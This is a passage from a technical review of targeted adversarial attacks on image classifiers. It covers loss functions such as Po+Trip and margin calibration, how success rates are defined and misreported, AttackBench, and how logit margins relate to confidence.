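Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) proposed an early fix in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*. They studied searches that use momentum, which add each new gradient to a running total and step in the direction of that total. If four successive gradients have sizes 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the last is less than 1% of the sum. Old gradients then determine the direction, and the perturbation stops adapting to the current image. They called this "noise curing". The standard momentum method avoids the imbalance by scaling every gradient to the same size, but the researchers found that successive perturbations were still very similar in the last few steps.

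Their replacement for cross-entropy measures distance inside a ball of radius one, using a geometry in which distances grow without limit towards the surface. The search divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a point u in the ball. The target v is a point just inside the surface, with a coordinate of 0.9999 for the target class and 0 for the others. The loss is the Poincaré distance between them:

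d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Along a straight line from the centre to the target, the gradient of this distance has size 2/(1 − u²), where u is the distance already covered. The gradient therefore grows as the search nears the target, from 2 at the centre to 2.7 halfway and 10.5 at u = 0.9. In practice, the gradient averaged over ten images grew only mildly over 20 steps. This is probably partly because the sum of 1,000 absolute logits is large, which keeps u well below 1 unless the target logit is much larger than all the others combined.

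The researchers combined this with a triplet loss, which compares the logits with both the target class and the correct class y. Written out, it is:

max((|z_y| − |z_t|) / ‖z‖₂ + γ, 0)

The triplet loss pushes the correct class's logit towards zero and the target's away from zero. With γ set to 0.007, its gradient becomes zero once the target's logit exceeds the correct class's in absolute value by 0.7% of the logit vector's length. Li and colleagues added this loss because they thought existing losses drew the image towards the target without driving it away from its correct class. This is only partly true of cross-entropy, because minimising it also lowers the correct class's logit while that class has much probability.

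After 20 steps, the average targeted success rate on the ensemble of five networks used to make the examples was 81.2% with cross-entropy, 85.2% with the Poincaré distance, and 88.2% with the Poincaré distance plus the triplet loss, a combination known as Po+Trip. Po+Trip therefore helps when the search is short.

#### Does a growing gradient make the search overshoot?

Zhao and colleagues objected that a growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the search jumps over the best solutions. In their transfer tests on an ensemble of similar networks, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps but fell behind it after 100. It did worse still on some ensembles of dissimilar networks.

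The results are a problem for Po+Trip, but overshooting is a doubtful explanation for them. The published algorithm multiplies the sign of the accumulated gradient by a fixed step size, so a larger gradient cannot lengthen the step. It can only give recent gradients more weight in the running total. Zhao and colleagues describe a momentum update that first scales every gradient to the same size, which would remove that effect too. They also found that changing the step size made little difference with any of the three losses, whereas a search that overshoots should improve with smaller steps.

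Weng and colleagues found that the gap between the target class and competing classes also levelled off under Po+Trip, only slightly later than under cross-entropy. This suggests a simpler explanation, that Po+Trip delayed the stall but did not prevent it.

### Temperature scaling and margin calibration

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but divided all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If cross-entropy normally stalls at a margin of 10, then with T = 5 it should stall at about 50. The gradient with respect to the target logit becomes (p − 1)/T, where p is now the confidence computed from the divided logits.

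The second method, margin calibration, divides the logits by the current gap between the two highest logits instead of by a constant. Once the target class has the highest logit, the rescaled margin is exactly 1, so the rescaled confidence can never exceed 0.73 and the gradient cannot fade in the usual way. The search has to treat the divisor as fixed when it computes the gradient, because with two classes the loss would otherwise be constant and its gradient zero.

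For a classifier with two classes, the gradient with respect to the target logit has these sizes:

| Margin | Plain cross-entropy | T = 5 | T = 20 | Margin calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 50 | less than 10⁻²¹ | 0.000009 | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |

The temperature also changes the direction of the gradient. A high temperature makes the rescaled probabilities nearly equal, so the search lowers all the rival classes slightly instead of concentrating on the closest ones. Weng and colleagues show that the rivals' effects then almost cancel out, because the final layer's weights for all the classes add up to roughly zero. This leaves the gradient of the logit loss divided by T, and the division doesn't affect a search that uses only the gradient's sign. In their experiments, searches with T = 50 and T = 100 behaved almost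 exactly like searches with the logit loss.

At the other extreme, a temperature close to zero gives all the weight to the highest rival, as the margin loss does before it goes flat. Changing the temperature therefore moves the loss continuously between the margin loss and the logit loss, with ordinary cross-entropy at T = 1. The best temperature in transfer tests depended on the network, and was about 5 for ResNet-50 and 20 or more for VGG-16. The main practical advantage of margin calibration is that it needs no such tuning.

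A third variant drops softmax and minimises the angle between the network's internal representation of the image and the final-layer weights for the target class. It worked on ResNet-50 but failed on VGG-16, and the paper does not establish why.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists Po+Trip, the logit loss and logit rescaling as alternative responses to the vanishing gradient. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), on recognising objects in remote-sensing images, uses the logit loss with an added penalty that keeps the perturbation smooth.

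### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) refined the idea behind margin calibration in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They also divide the logits by the gap between the top two, but then multiply them by a factor t, chosen at every step to minimise rounding errors in the gradient. In their analysis, t should be as large as the computer's precision allows until the target class leads, which concentrates the gradient on the highest-scoring rival class. Once the target leads, the best t depends on the logits. With a single rival, it is about 1.28, which gives a gradient only 4% larger than t = 1 does.

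In their experiments, adjusting t instead of fixing it at 1 gave equally small gains, changing robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with several losses against 30 defended models. The new loss gave lower robust accuracy than plain cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 models, usually by a few points or less. The main exception was a CIFAR-10 defence that seemed to keep 79.1% accuracy against cross-entropy but only 40.1% against either the new loss or the margin loss. The margin loss was less consistent and did worse than cross-entropy on 12 models.

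All these searches were untargeted, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks at a different point in a targeted search. An untargeted search lowers the probability of the correct class, and its gradient is scaled by one minus that probability. If the model starts out 99.9% confident in the correct class, this factor starts at 0.001. In a targeted search from the same image, the factor starts near 1 and becomes small only after the search has succeeded. A loss that fixes an untargeted search may therefore do little to help a targeted one.

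*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for classes 1, 2 and 3. The source point is (0, −1), class 1 is correct, and the L2 limit is 0.8. The best untargeted move under cross-entropy is straight up to (0, −0.2), which maximises the combined probability of classes 2 and 3. But they share that probability equally, and class 1's logit is still 0.2 higher than either of theirs. Under the margin loss, the best move is diagonal, towards one of the two classes, and it changes the prediction. Cross-entropy also succeeds when class 3 is the fixed target, ending near (0.68, −0.57) with class 3's logit ahead by 0.10.

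A 2026 experiment found the same pattern on ResNet-50. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) used Square Attack, a search that tries random changes and needs no gradients, with a budget of 15,000 steps:

| Loss and goal | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, any wrong class | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy, target fixed during the search | 98.0% | 1,791 |
| Cross-entropy, favourable target known in advance | 99.0% | 1,865 |
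| Margin loss, any wrong class | 98.7% | 1,453 |

With a fixed target, 13 more attacks using cross-entropy succeeded, and it nearly matched the margin loss. The paper attributes this to the fact that the margin loss always pushes toward the strongest wrong class, which untargeted cross-entropy does not do. The test used only about 100 images, and it cannot show how much fading gradients matter because the search used no gradients.

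In some classifiers, the computed cross-entropy gradient is zero from the start of the search. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in networks that classify ballots as marked or unmarked. AutoAttack's ratio loss would normally help, but its denominator needs more than two classes. The researchers kept only the numerator, the difference between the two logits, and the search then worked.

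## Measuring the success rate and recognising a failed search

After a search, the tester gives the altered image to the model and checks whether the top class is the target class. The targeted success rate is the share of attempts that pass this check. Researchers also use "success rate" for other measures, and the same images can score 1% on one and 49% on another. A low rate can mislead even when the count is correct, because either a weak search or a robust model can cause failures.

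### What counts as a success

*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines the success rate in the standard way, as the proportion of altered images that the model classifies as the target class. Three other measures are easy to confuse with it. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 examples on a surrogate model, and 600 of them reach the target class there. The victim model misclassifies 450 of the 1,000, ranks the target among its top five classes for 200, and ranks it first for 90, all of which had also worked on the surrogate. The success rate on the victim is 9%.

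| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success rate | 90 of 1,000 | 9% |
| Any misclassification | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| Target in the top five | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Success among examples that worked on the surrogate | 90 of 600 | 15% |

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) reported both the misclassification rate and the targeted success rate for the same targeted examples. They made the examples on DenseNet-121, using the momentum method with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and tested them on VGG-19. VGG-19 misclassified 48.6% of the images but assigned the target class to only 1.4%.

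Which version of their own method performed better also depended on the measure. Both versions steer the model's internal features towards the target class. The version that also pushes the features away from the source image's class caused more errors on VGG-19 (91.9% against 81.2%), but the version that instead pushes them away from their original values reached the target more often (29.0% against 21.7%).

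Counting an attack as a success whenever the target is among the classifier's top five classes can hide most of the difference between two methods. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make new pictures of a subject that a classifier would assign to the target class. With full access to a vision transformer, their method put the target first in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 63.9% for a competing method. The top-five rates were 94.9% and 89.7%, which reduced the gap from 22 points to 5. These pictures do not stay within a small ε, so the rates do not apply to small perturbations. Top-five counting would also score the unaltered image as a success if the target was already the classifier's second choice.

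Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, define the transfer rate as a share of the examples constructed on the surrogate model. This rate is useful for checking whether working examples carry over to the victim model, but it can make a weak search look successful. If a search reaches the target for 10 of 1,000 images on the surrogate, and for 5 of those on the victim, the transfer rate is 50% but the overall success rate is 0.5%.

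Inkawhich and colleagues counted only images that both models had classified correctly before the change. This filter affects the targeted success rate much less than it affects a misclassification rate, because an ordinary mistake seldom produces the target class.

### Near misses

Some failed attempts end in a class that resembles the target. In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) drew a few straight black lines on photographs. Randomly chosen targets were hard to reach, but images that missed often ended up in a similar class, such as "barn spider" when the target was "tarantula". They call this observation anecdotal. Drawing lines also restricts the search very differently from limiting the change to each pixel, so near misses may be more or less common with ordinary perturbations.

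Other failed searches produce a class close to that of the source image. In the large study by Ozbulak and colleagues, most examples that fooled a second model were classified as one of the top five classes for the unaltered image. If a tester aims a picture of a dog at "tarantula", a result of "barn spider" suggests that the search moved the image towards the target, while another breed of dog does not. The targeted success rate counts both results as failures, and the misclassification rate counts both as successes.

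A tester can distinguish different kinds of failure by recording the top class for each failed attempt and the target's rank before and after the search. A target that rises from 800th place to 2nd may come first with a slightly larger limit on the perturbation. If the target stays at 800th, this suggests that something is wrong with the search or that the target is very hard to reach.

### Testing from saved files

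Saving an image in an ordinary file rounds its pixel values to multiples of 1/255. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test the unrounded values, and recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them on another model. Doing the same makes sense for a white-box test, since an image file sent to a classifier can't contain unrounded values.

Rounding moves each value by up to half a step, or 0.5/255. That is about 3% of a 16/255 limit, so rounding rarely matters at that limit. It matters much more in a search for the smallest perturbation, which may change no value by more than about one step.

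PNG keeps the rounded pixel values exactly. JPG compression also discards fine detail, so an example can work as a PNG and fail as a JPG. The tester should use the format the classifier will receive, and name it in the results.

It also helps to round the source image before the search, especially after resizing. Suppose a resized pixel has the value 100.6 on the scale of 0 to 255, and the search raises it by the full limit of 16. The result, 116.6, rounds to 117, which is 16.4 above the original value and over the limit. If the tester first rounds the source pixel to 101, the search can raise it by exactly 16, to 117.

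An image is less likely to keep a specific wrong class after conversion than to remain misclassified. In the drawing study, four people copied the lines by hand onto printed photographs, and the researchers scanned the results. Some of the line patterns came from an untargeted search designed to tolerate drawing errors. Among usable scans of these, 77.8% were classified differently from the scan of the unmarked photograph, but only 25.9% received the same new class as the digital version. Hand copying changes an image far more than saving a file does, but the gap is a reason to check for the target class itself after any conversion.

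### Checking what a published rate counts

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues defines the attack success rate as the share of examples whose predicted class differs from the correct class. The formula has no target class, although the review also reports results for targeted attacks.

Its numbers suggest that the reviewers did count only predictions of the target class as successes in those results. An adversarially trained victim misclassified about 40% of the images even under weak untargeted methods, probably because it misclassifies many unaltered ones. Under the printed formula, targeted examples should also score about 40% on that victim, but nearly all the targeted methods score between 0% and 0.3%. The one exception, OPS, scores 45.2%, possibly because any error was counted as a success for that method.

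In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested 20 networks, each on adversarial examples made using that same network. They report a mean success rate of 0.8706 for targeted attacks and 0.8707 for untargeted ones, but do not define success. If they counted a targeted attack as successful only when the network predicted the target class, then forcing a chosen wrong class was as easy as forcing any wrong class, which would contradict most earlier results.

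Their transfer results make that reading even less likely. Targeted examples from projected gradient descent succeeded on other networks 75% of the time, and untargeted ones 46%. Counting any wrong answer as a success would explain how targeted examples could do better, but not why Carlini and Wagner's L2 search scored 93% on other networks, whether targeted or not, which is higher than the average on the original networks. Zhang and Li found that untargeted examples from the same method fooled four other networks only 3% to 5% of the time, and that targeted ones never produced the target class.

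Most of the attacks in the 2025 study had transfer rates between 89% and 94%, regardless of how they worked. That would happen if the networks were already misclassifying most of the unaltered images, for example because of an error in preparing them. The paper does not show whether this happened, so its figures are not reliable as targeted success rates. A tester can detect the problem by running the unaltered images through the same code and counting the errors.

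### White-box success rates on undefended models

With full access to an undefended ImageNet classifier and a common limit, a good search should reach almost any target. These are some published rates:

| Source | Model | Search | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li, 2018 | Inception v3 | L-BFGS | 96.1% |
| | | Repeated gradient-sign steps | 85.4% |
| | | Carlini and Wagner | 93.2% |
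| | | Momentum method | 99.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 | Po+Trip | 100% |
| | | Logit loss | 57.2% |

The 2018 success rates are mainly of historical interest. Zhang and Li report no common limit or number of steps for the searches, which changed the images by very different amounts. In their transfer test, the average change per pixel value was 0.78 for Carlini and Wagner's targeted search and 13.55 for the momentum method, apparently on a 0–255 scale. The momentum method's higher success rate is therefore not evidence that it searches better.

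Recent methods can also reach success rates close to 100%. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trained a network to generate the perturbations. Its success rate, averaged over eight target classes, was 98.2% on Inception v3 and 97.8% on ResNet-152.

Two of the lower rates in the table clearly reflect failed searches. Carlini and Wagner reached the target on every image in their own tests with the same type of network, Inception v3, so the 6.8% failure rate in 2018 probably came from the settings.

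The logit loss result is even clearer, because all the methods in the 2026 review used the same ResNet-50, the same 1,000 images and the same limit of 16/255. The logit loss missed the target on 428 images, and Po+Trip reached it on all of them. The review compared 16 single-surrogate methods by input transformation or loss function. Ten of them scored at least 97%, and the lowest scored 14.2%. The logit loss may have done badly here because it never pushes a rival class's logit down, but the review does not test that explanation.

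### White-box rates on adversarially trained models

Tests of adversarially trained models usually count any wrong class as a success. The resulting rate is an upper bound on the targeted success rate, because every image that reaches the target class is also misclassified. If the strongest possible search leaves a model with 60% accuracy, no targeted search within the same perturbation limit can succeed on more than 40% of the images. The targeted rate is usually much lower. A weaker search may miss some adversarial examples, which would make the measured bound too low.

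Recent figures for individual target classes are scarce, and the 2022 results from Lin and colleagues are relative gains, not success rates.

### Robust model or failed search?

If one search finds an example within the limit, any search that found none has failed on that image. If no search finds one, the tester can change the search and see whether the result changes.

| Check | Sign of a failed search |
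|---|---|
| Use many more steps | The success rate keeps rising |
| Add random restarts, with as many steps in each | New images reach the target |
| Raise ε | The rate falls, or stays below 100% with no limit |
| Change the loss | The rate jumps |
| Inspect the gradient | Many entries are exactly zero or undefined |
| Run a search that needs no gradients | It succeeds where the gradient search failed |

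The number of steps can make an enormous difference, as it did for Carlini and Wagner's search on Tondi and colleagues' traffic signs.

Raising the limit ε gives two checks on the search. Any image allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so the best possible success rate cannot fall as ε grows. If the measured rate falls, as it did for the one-step targeted search on ImageNet, the search is missing adversarial examples that exist. With no limit, the search could replace the source image with a photograph of the target class, so it should succeed every time.

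The two-pixel classifier shows how a vanishing gradient can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Multiplying all its logits by 100 never changes which class comes first, so the smallest change that reaches the target stays the same. But the source image's logits go from 8, 2 and 4 to 800, 200 and 400, and the target's softmax probability falls to about 10⁻²⁶¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and a gradient calculated from the rounded probability is zero or undefined, so the search never moves and the success rate falls to 0%. A loss calculated directly from the logits still works, as it did on the defensively distilled networks.

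A tester should check the gradient at the source image and at the point where the search stopped. If the gradient is zero at the source image, the search had no direction to follow. A small gradient there is a problem if the search scales its steps by the gradient's size. A tiny gradient at the end is harmless if the classifier already assigns the image to the target class with high confidence.

Comparing which images fail is also informative, but only if the searches differ enough. *Opportunistic Target Selection* tested two adversarially trained ImageNet models on 50 images with searches that need no gradients. On the larger model, the searches either succeeded within 100 steps or failed after the full budget for most images. Square Attack failed on 22 images when it accepted any wrong class, and on 21 in each of two versions that aimed at a particular class. The failed images were nearly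 the same each time, and the paper concludes that these images were infeasible.

The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion. All three versions make the same kind of random changes, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. The paper's other search, SimBA, succeeded on only 22% to 28% of the images across the two models, while Square Attack succeeded on 56% to 70%. Many of the images on which SimBA failed therefore did have adversarial examples, and a strong gradient search might find some for images on which Square Attack failed. Only a mathematical proof for a given image and limit can rule out an adversarial example.

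### AttackBench

Software can also cause a search to fail. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. It tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

The best known result for each image was the smallest perturbation that any implementation had found, and each implementation was scored by how close it came to these results. Suppose the best known changes for five images are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 steps of 1/255. The best results leave no image correctly classified at a limit of 12 steps, so for each image an implementation gets 12 points minus the size of the change it found, or no points if it failed.

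| Image | Best known change | Points | Change found by the tested search | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 36 | | 29 |

The tested search scores 29/36, or 81 out of 100. The paper calculates the score from the area under a curve of accuracy against the limit, which gives the same answer when the model classifies all the source images correctly. It calls this score local optimality, and the average over several models global optimality. Even with a score of 100, there may be a smaller perturbation that every implementation missed.

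These were the two best methods for each norm by global optimality. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4; FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8; FMN 87.5 |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2; Auto-PGD 90.9 | Auto-PGD 98.0; PDPGD 97.3 |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6; Auto-PGD aimed at several classes 98.1 |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD aimed at several classes 97.6; ordinary Auto-PGD 97.5 | Auto-PGD aimed at several classes 99.2; PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

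Many of the gaps are too small to matter, but a poor implementation can lower an attack's score by much more. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 with the original code and about 26 with the version in the ART library. The ART version defaults to five random starts instead of one, and the extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search could try smaller limits. Restarts therefore help only if the tester allows extra computation for them.

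Cinà and colleagues also measured how often each implementation succeeded with no limit on the size of the perturbation. (The paper gives the expected rate as zero, evidently a mistake for 100%.) On CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, one library's version of the BB method succeeded on only 42.9% of images, which suggests a fault in the search or its settings. An implementation can pass this check and still search poorly. In L0, PDPGD succeeded on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images but scored only 39.3 for optimality, because most of its perturbations were much larger than necessary.

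The researchers shortened the usual long runs of Carlini and Wagner's method to fit the budget, which put it at a disadvantage. Some implementations also make two backward passes per step when one is enough. On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, the weakest implementation succeeded on 86.2% of images even with no limit, so that figure is a poor measure of what the full method can do.

All these tests counted any wrong class as a success, so the ranking may differ for targeted searches. The scoring method still works if the tester counts only perturbations that produce the target class. Running two or three good implementations on the same images and targets is enough to show which failures are caused by the software.

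## Reading and setting the confidence in the target class

A targeted attack succeeds as soon as the target class ranks first. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, the confidence in that class can be anything from just over 0.001 to 1. A tester who wants a confident result has to set either a margin between the logits or a minimum probability.

### What a margin of κ guarantees

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_t) expresses the target's confidence p through the gaps between logits:

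p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_t)), summed over the K − 1 rival classes

Suppose the target leads its closest rival by exactly κ. That rival adds e^−κ to the sum. Each of the others adds at most the same amount, because none of them has a higher logit. The sum therefore lies between e^−κ and (K − 1)e^−κ, which gives:

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^−κ) ≤ p ≤ 1 / (1 + e^−κ)

For a given margin, the confidence is lowest when all the rivals tie, and close to the upper bound when only one of them has a logit near the target's. The two-pixel classifier reaches the lower bound at (0.4, 0.8). Both rivals have a logit of 4 there, so a margin of 4 gives a confidence of 0.96. It would be 0.98 with only one rival.

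| κ | Confidence with 10 classes | Confidence with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.001 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.88 | 0.007 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.943 to 0.993 | 0.13 to 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 to 0.99995 | 0.957 to 0.99995 |

With κ = 0, a search only has to make the target the most probable class. With κ = 5, the target is 148 times as probable as its closest rival, but its confidence can still be as low as 0.13. This happens when each of 999 rivals has 1/148 of the target's probability, because together they have nearly seven times the target's probability.

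If the search ends with a margin larger than κ, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound does not, so the confidence can be higher than the table shows. If the search ends with a margin smaller than κ, the lower bound no longer holds.

Rearranging the lower bound gives the margin that guarantees a chosen confidence:

κ = ln(K − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

The second term alone is the smallest margin that could produce that confidence, whatever the number of classes.

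| Confidence | Smallest possible margin | Margin that guarantees it, 10 classes | Margin that guarantees it, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 13.8 |

The table also gives the range of margins consistent with a confidence reported in a paper. For example, a confidence of 0.99 on an ImageNet classifier means the margin was between 4.6 and 11.5.

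When a paper gives the two highest probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio is the exact margin. In the example from Labib and colleagues, the classifier labeled a goose as an albatross by 48.57% to 48.51%, a margin of only about 0.001.

### Stopping at a minimum confidence

A tester can also set a minimum confidence directly, using an option in the targeted version of DeepFool by Labib and colleagues, which takes at most 100 steps. This lets the margin vary, whereas κ sets a minimum margin and lets the confidence vary.

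They ran the method with four settings on ImageNet. The perturbation is an L2 distance, as a percentage of a maximum distance.

| Minimum confidence | Mean confidence reached | Success rate | Perturbation | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 99% | 1.44% | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 99% | 1.55% | 24 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 99% | 1.73% | 26 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 98% | 2.03% | 29 |

Without a minimum, the average confidence was only about a third, even though 99% of attempts succeeded. Raising it to 0.94 took 41% more perturbation but only six more steps, so most of the search went into reaching the class at all. On three smaller sets of images, the extra perturbation for a minimum of 0.90 was similar:

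| Images | Mean confidence, no minimum | Mean confidence, minimum of 0.90 | Extra perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.53 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Satellite photographs | 0.53 | 0.93 | 50% |
| Traffic signs | 0.65 | 0.96 | 24% |

The paper measures image quality with SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. SSIM stayed at 0.99 for every ImageNet setting and fell by at most 0.01 on the other datasets, but two decimal places are too coarse to show much at this level. For the goose, SSIM was 0.9999 after the original DeepFool and 0.9909 after the targeted version.

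The amount an image must change to produce a confident result may depend heavily on the classifier. With a minimum confidence of 0.95, the method succeeded on 97% of images on ResNet-50, with an average perturbation of 2.14% and an SSIM of 0.99. On a vision transformer it succeeded on 89%, with a perturbation of 11.27% and an SSIM of 0.89. Labib and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the transformer is more robust. But they give no results for the transformer without a minimum, so it is unclear how much of the extra change was needed to reach the target class and how much to raise its confidence. Attacks on the transformer also took 67 steps on average, so some may have failed only because of the 100-step limit.

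The paper presents its method as the first known one that lets the tester specify a confidence score. This leaves out κ, which sets a minimum confidence through the lower bound above, and at least one earlier stopping rule. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel of each image. In each round, their search combines 400 candidate changes to produce 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gives the target class a higher probability. On CIFAR-10, the search stopped when that probability passed 50%, or after 100 rounds.

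A target confidence of 50% is a natural threshold because no other class can then rank higher. A lower confidence can also be enough, since a target at 20% ranks first if every other class is below 20%.

Su and colleagues also reported confidence separately from success, averaged over only the successful images. The average was 73.22% on CIFAR-10 and 22.91% on ImageNet. The two figures come from searches with different objectives. On ImageNet, the objective was only to lower the probability of the correct class, and the search stopped once that probability fell below 5%. The objective did not include raising the probability of any particular wrong class, so low confidence in the winning class is unsurprising.

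### Requiring a probability of 0.999

The definition of success can also include a minimum confidence, and a strict minimum greatly changes the success rate. In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) counted an image as a success only if the classifier gave the target class a probability of at least 0.999. They ran two targeted searches on 100 source images and ten ImageNet classifiers, making 1,000 attempts per search with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

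One search took five gradient-sign steps of 2/255 and then measured the confidence in the target class. The other was an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. It repeatedly mutated and recombined copies of the source image, favouring those with a higher target probability, until that probability reached 0.999 or the search had run for 103,000 rounds.

The gradient search put the target class first in all 1,000 attempts, so it always succeeded by the usual definition, but only 549 of the images met the strict definition by reaching a confidence of 0.999. The evolutionary search reached 0.999 in 716 attempts. This does not show that it is the better search, because it could keep going until it met the requirement, while the gradient search always stopped after five steps. Chitic and colleagues say they did not intend to compare performance, and chose 0.999 largely because so many of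 the gradient search's images had reached it.

The two searches also met the requirement on different images:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Both searches reached 0.999 | 437 |
| Only the gradient search did | 112 |
| Only the evolutionary search did | 279 |
| Neither did | 172 |

Keeping only the high-confidence images therefore selects a different set for each search. Chitic and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the 437 cases in which both searches succeeded.

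Every image in those 437 pairs had passed the same confidence threshold, so comparing them is a useful test of whether images with equal confidence behave alike. The researchers cut each image into four squares and rearranged them. The original classifier still assigned the target class to 41.8% of the images from the gradient search, but to only 4.5% of those from the evolutionary search. The other classifiers assigned the target class to 5.4% of the intact images from the gradient search and to none from the evolutionary search.

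Chitic and colleagues found that the gradient search made mostly smooth, low-frequency changes, while the evolutionary search made changes resembling white noise. This probably explains part of the difference. The stopping threshold may also explain some of it. The evolutionary search stopped as soon as it reached 0.999, when the margin was probably between 6.9 and 13.8. The gradient search had no such stopping rule and may have gone well beyond that threshold. The paper reports probabilities, not logits, so readers can't check this.

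### The same confidence with very different logits

Once confidence is close to 1, it can barely rise further, but the target logit can keep growing. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, demonstrated this with three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. ResNet-50 classified all three as "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their target logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000.

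For comparison, the same network's highest logit on unaltered images from ImageNet's validation set was about 52 across all classes and about 23 for "radio". All three images were therefore far outside the normal range. Their confidence was identical, even though the third image's logit was 40 times as high as the first's.

Rounding can make the computed confidence exactly 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves it at 1. This happens once the margin passes about 17 with a single close rival, or about 24 if all 999 rivals tie. Published tables stop showing differences in confidence at much smaller margins, because 0.995 prints as 1.00 to two decimal places, and a margin of 5.3 can be enough to reach 0.995.

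In a follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) tracked 1,000 examples on ResNet-50 over 100 steps, using repeated gradient-sign steps and Carlini and Wagner's L2 search with κ = 40. With both methods, the average confidence reached about 100% within a few steps, while the highest logit kept rising, more steeply with the L2 search.

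In the 2018 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues also compared confidence with transfer, which they used to measure an example's strength. They took 2,500 ImageNet images that three networks classified correctly and increased the target logit for 500 steps, testing each image on the other networks after every step. For examples made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, confidence jumped to nearly 100% almost immediately, when few examples transferred, and stayed there as the share that transferred rose to 100%.

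The final figure is 100% because the researchers first removed every example that had not transferred by the last step, which was between 200 and 500 of the 2,500 for each pair of networks. They also set no limit on the perturbation, so the later images had larger changes as well as higher logits. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often examples transfer within a normal limit, and it cannot separate the effect of a high logit from that of a large change. It does show that two examples with the same confidence can behave very differently on another network.

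### Raising two classes at once

High confidence can conceal large differences, and low confidence can too. Ozbulak and colleagues made a second set of examples by raising the logits of two chosen classes, c and d, together. Each step changes the image by:

α∇z_c + β∇z_d

The search gives the larger weight to whichever class is behind, so neither gets far ahead. Once both logits are much higher than all the others, only the gap between them affects the confidence of the leading class:

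p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_c − z_d)))

A gap of 0.4 between the top two logits gives a confidence of 0.60, whether the logits are 20 and 19.6 or 300 and 299.6. With two classes, the confidence in the top class cannot fall below 0.5, but raising the logits of three classes equally would bring it down to about 0.33, and raising ten would bring it down to about 0.1.

On VGG-16, the average confidence stayed near 0.6 throughout the search, while the share of examples that transferred to ResNet-50 kept rising. A tester who judged these examples by their confidence would have called them weak at every stage. Removing failed examples and not limiting the perturbation affect this result in the same way as the previous one.

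The paper misleadingly traces the idea of raising two classes' scores to Carlini and Wagner's method, whose loss is not designed to raise a second class. Two-class examples are specially constructed, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary low-confidence examples are stronger than their confidence suggests.

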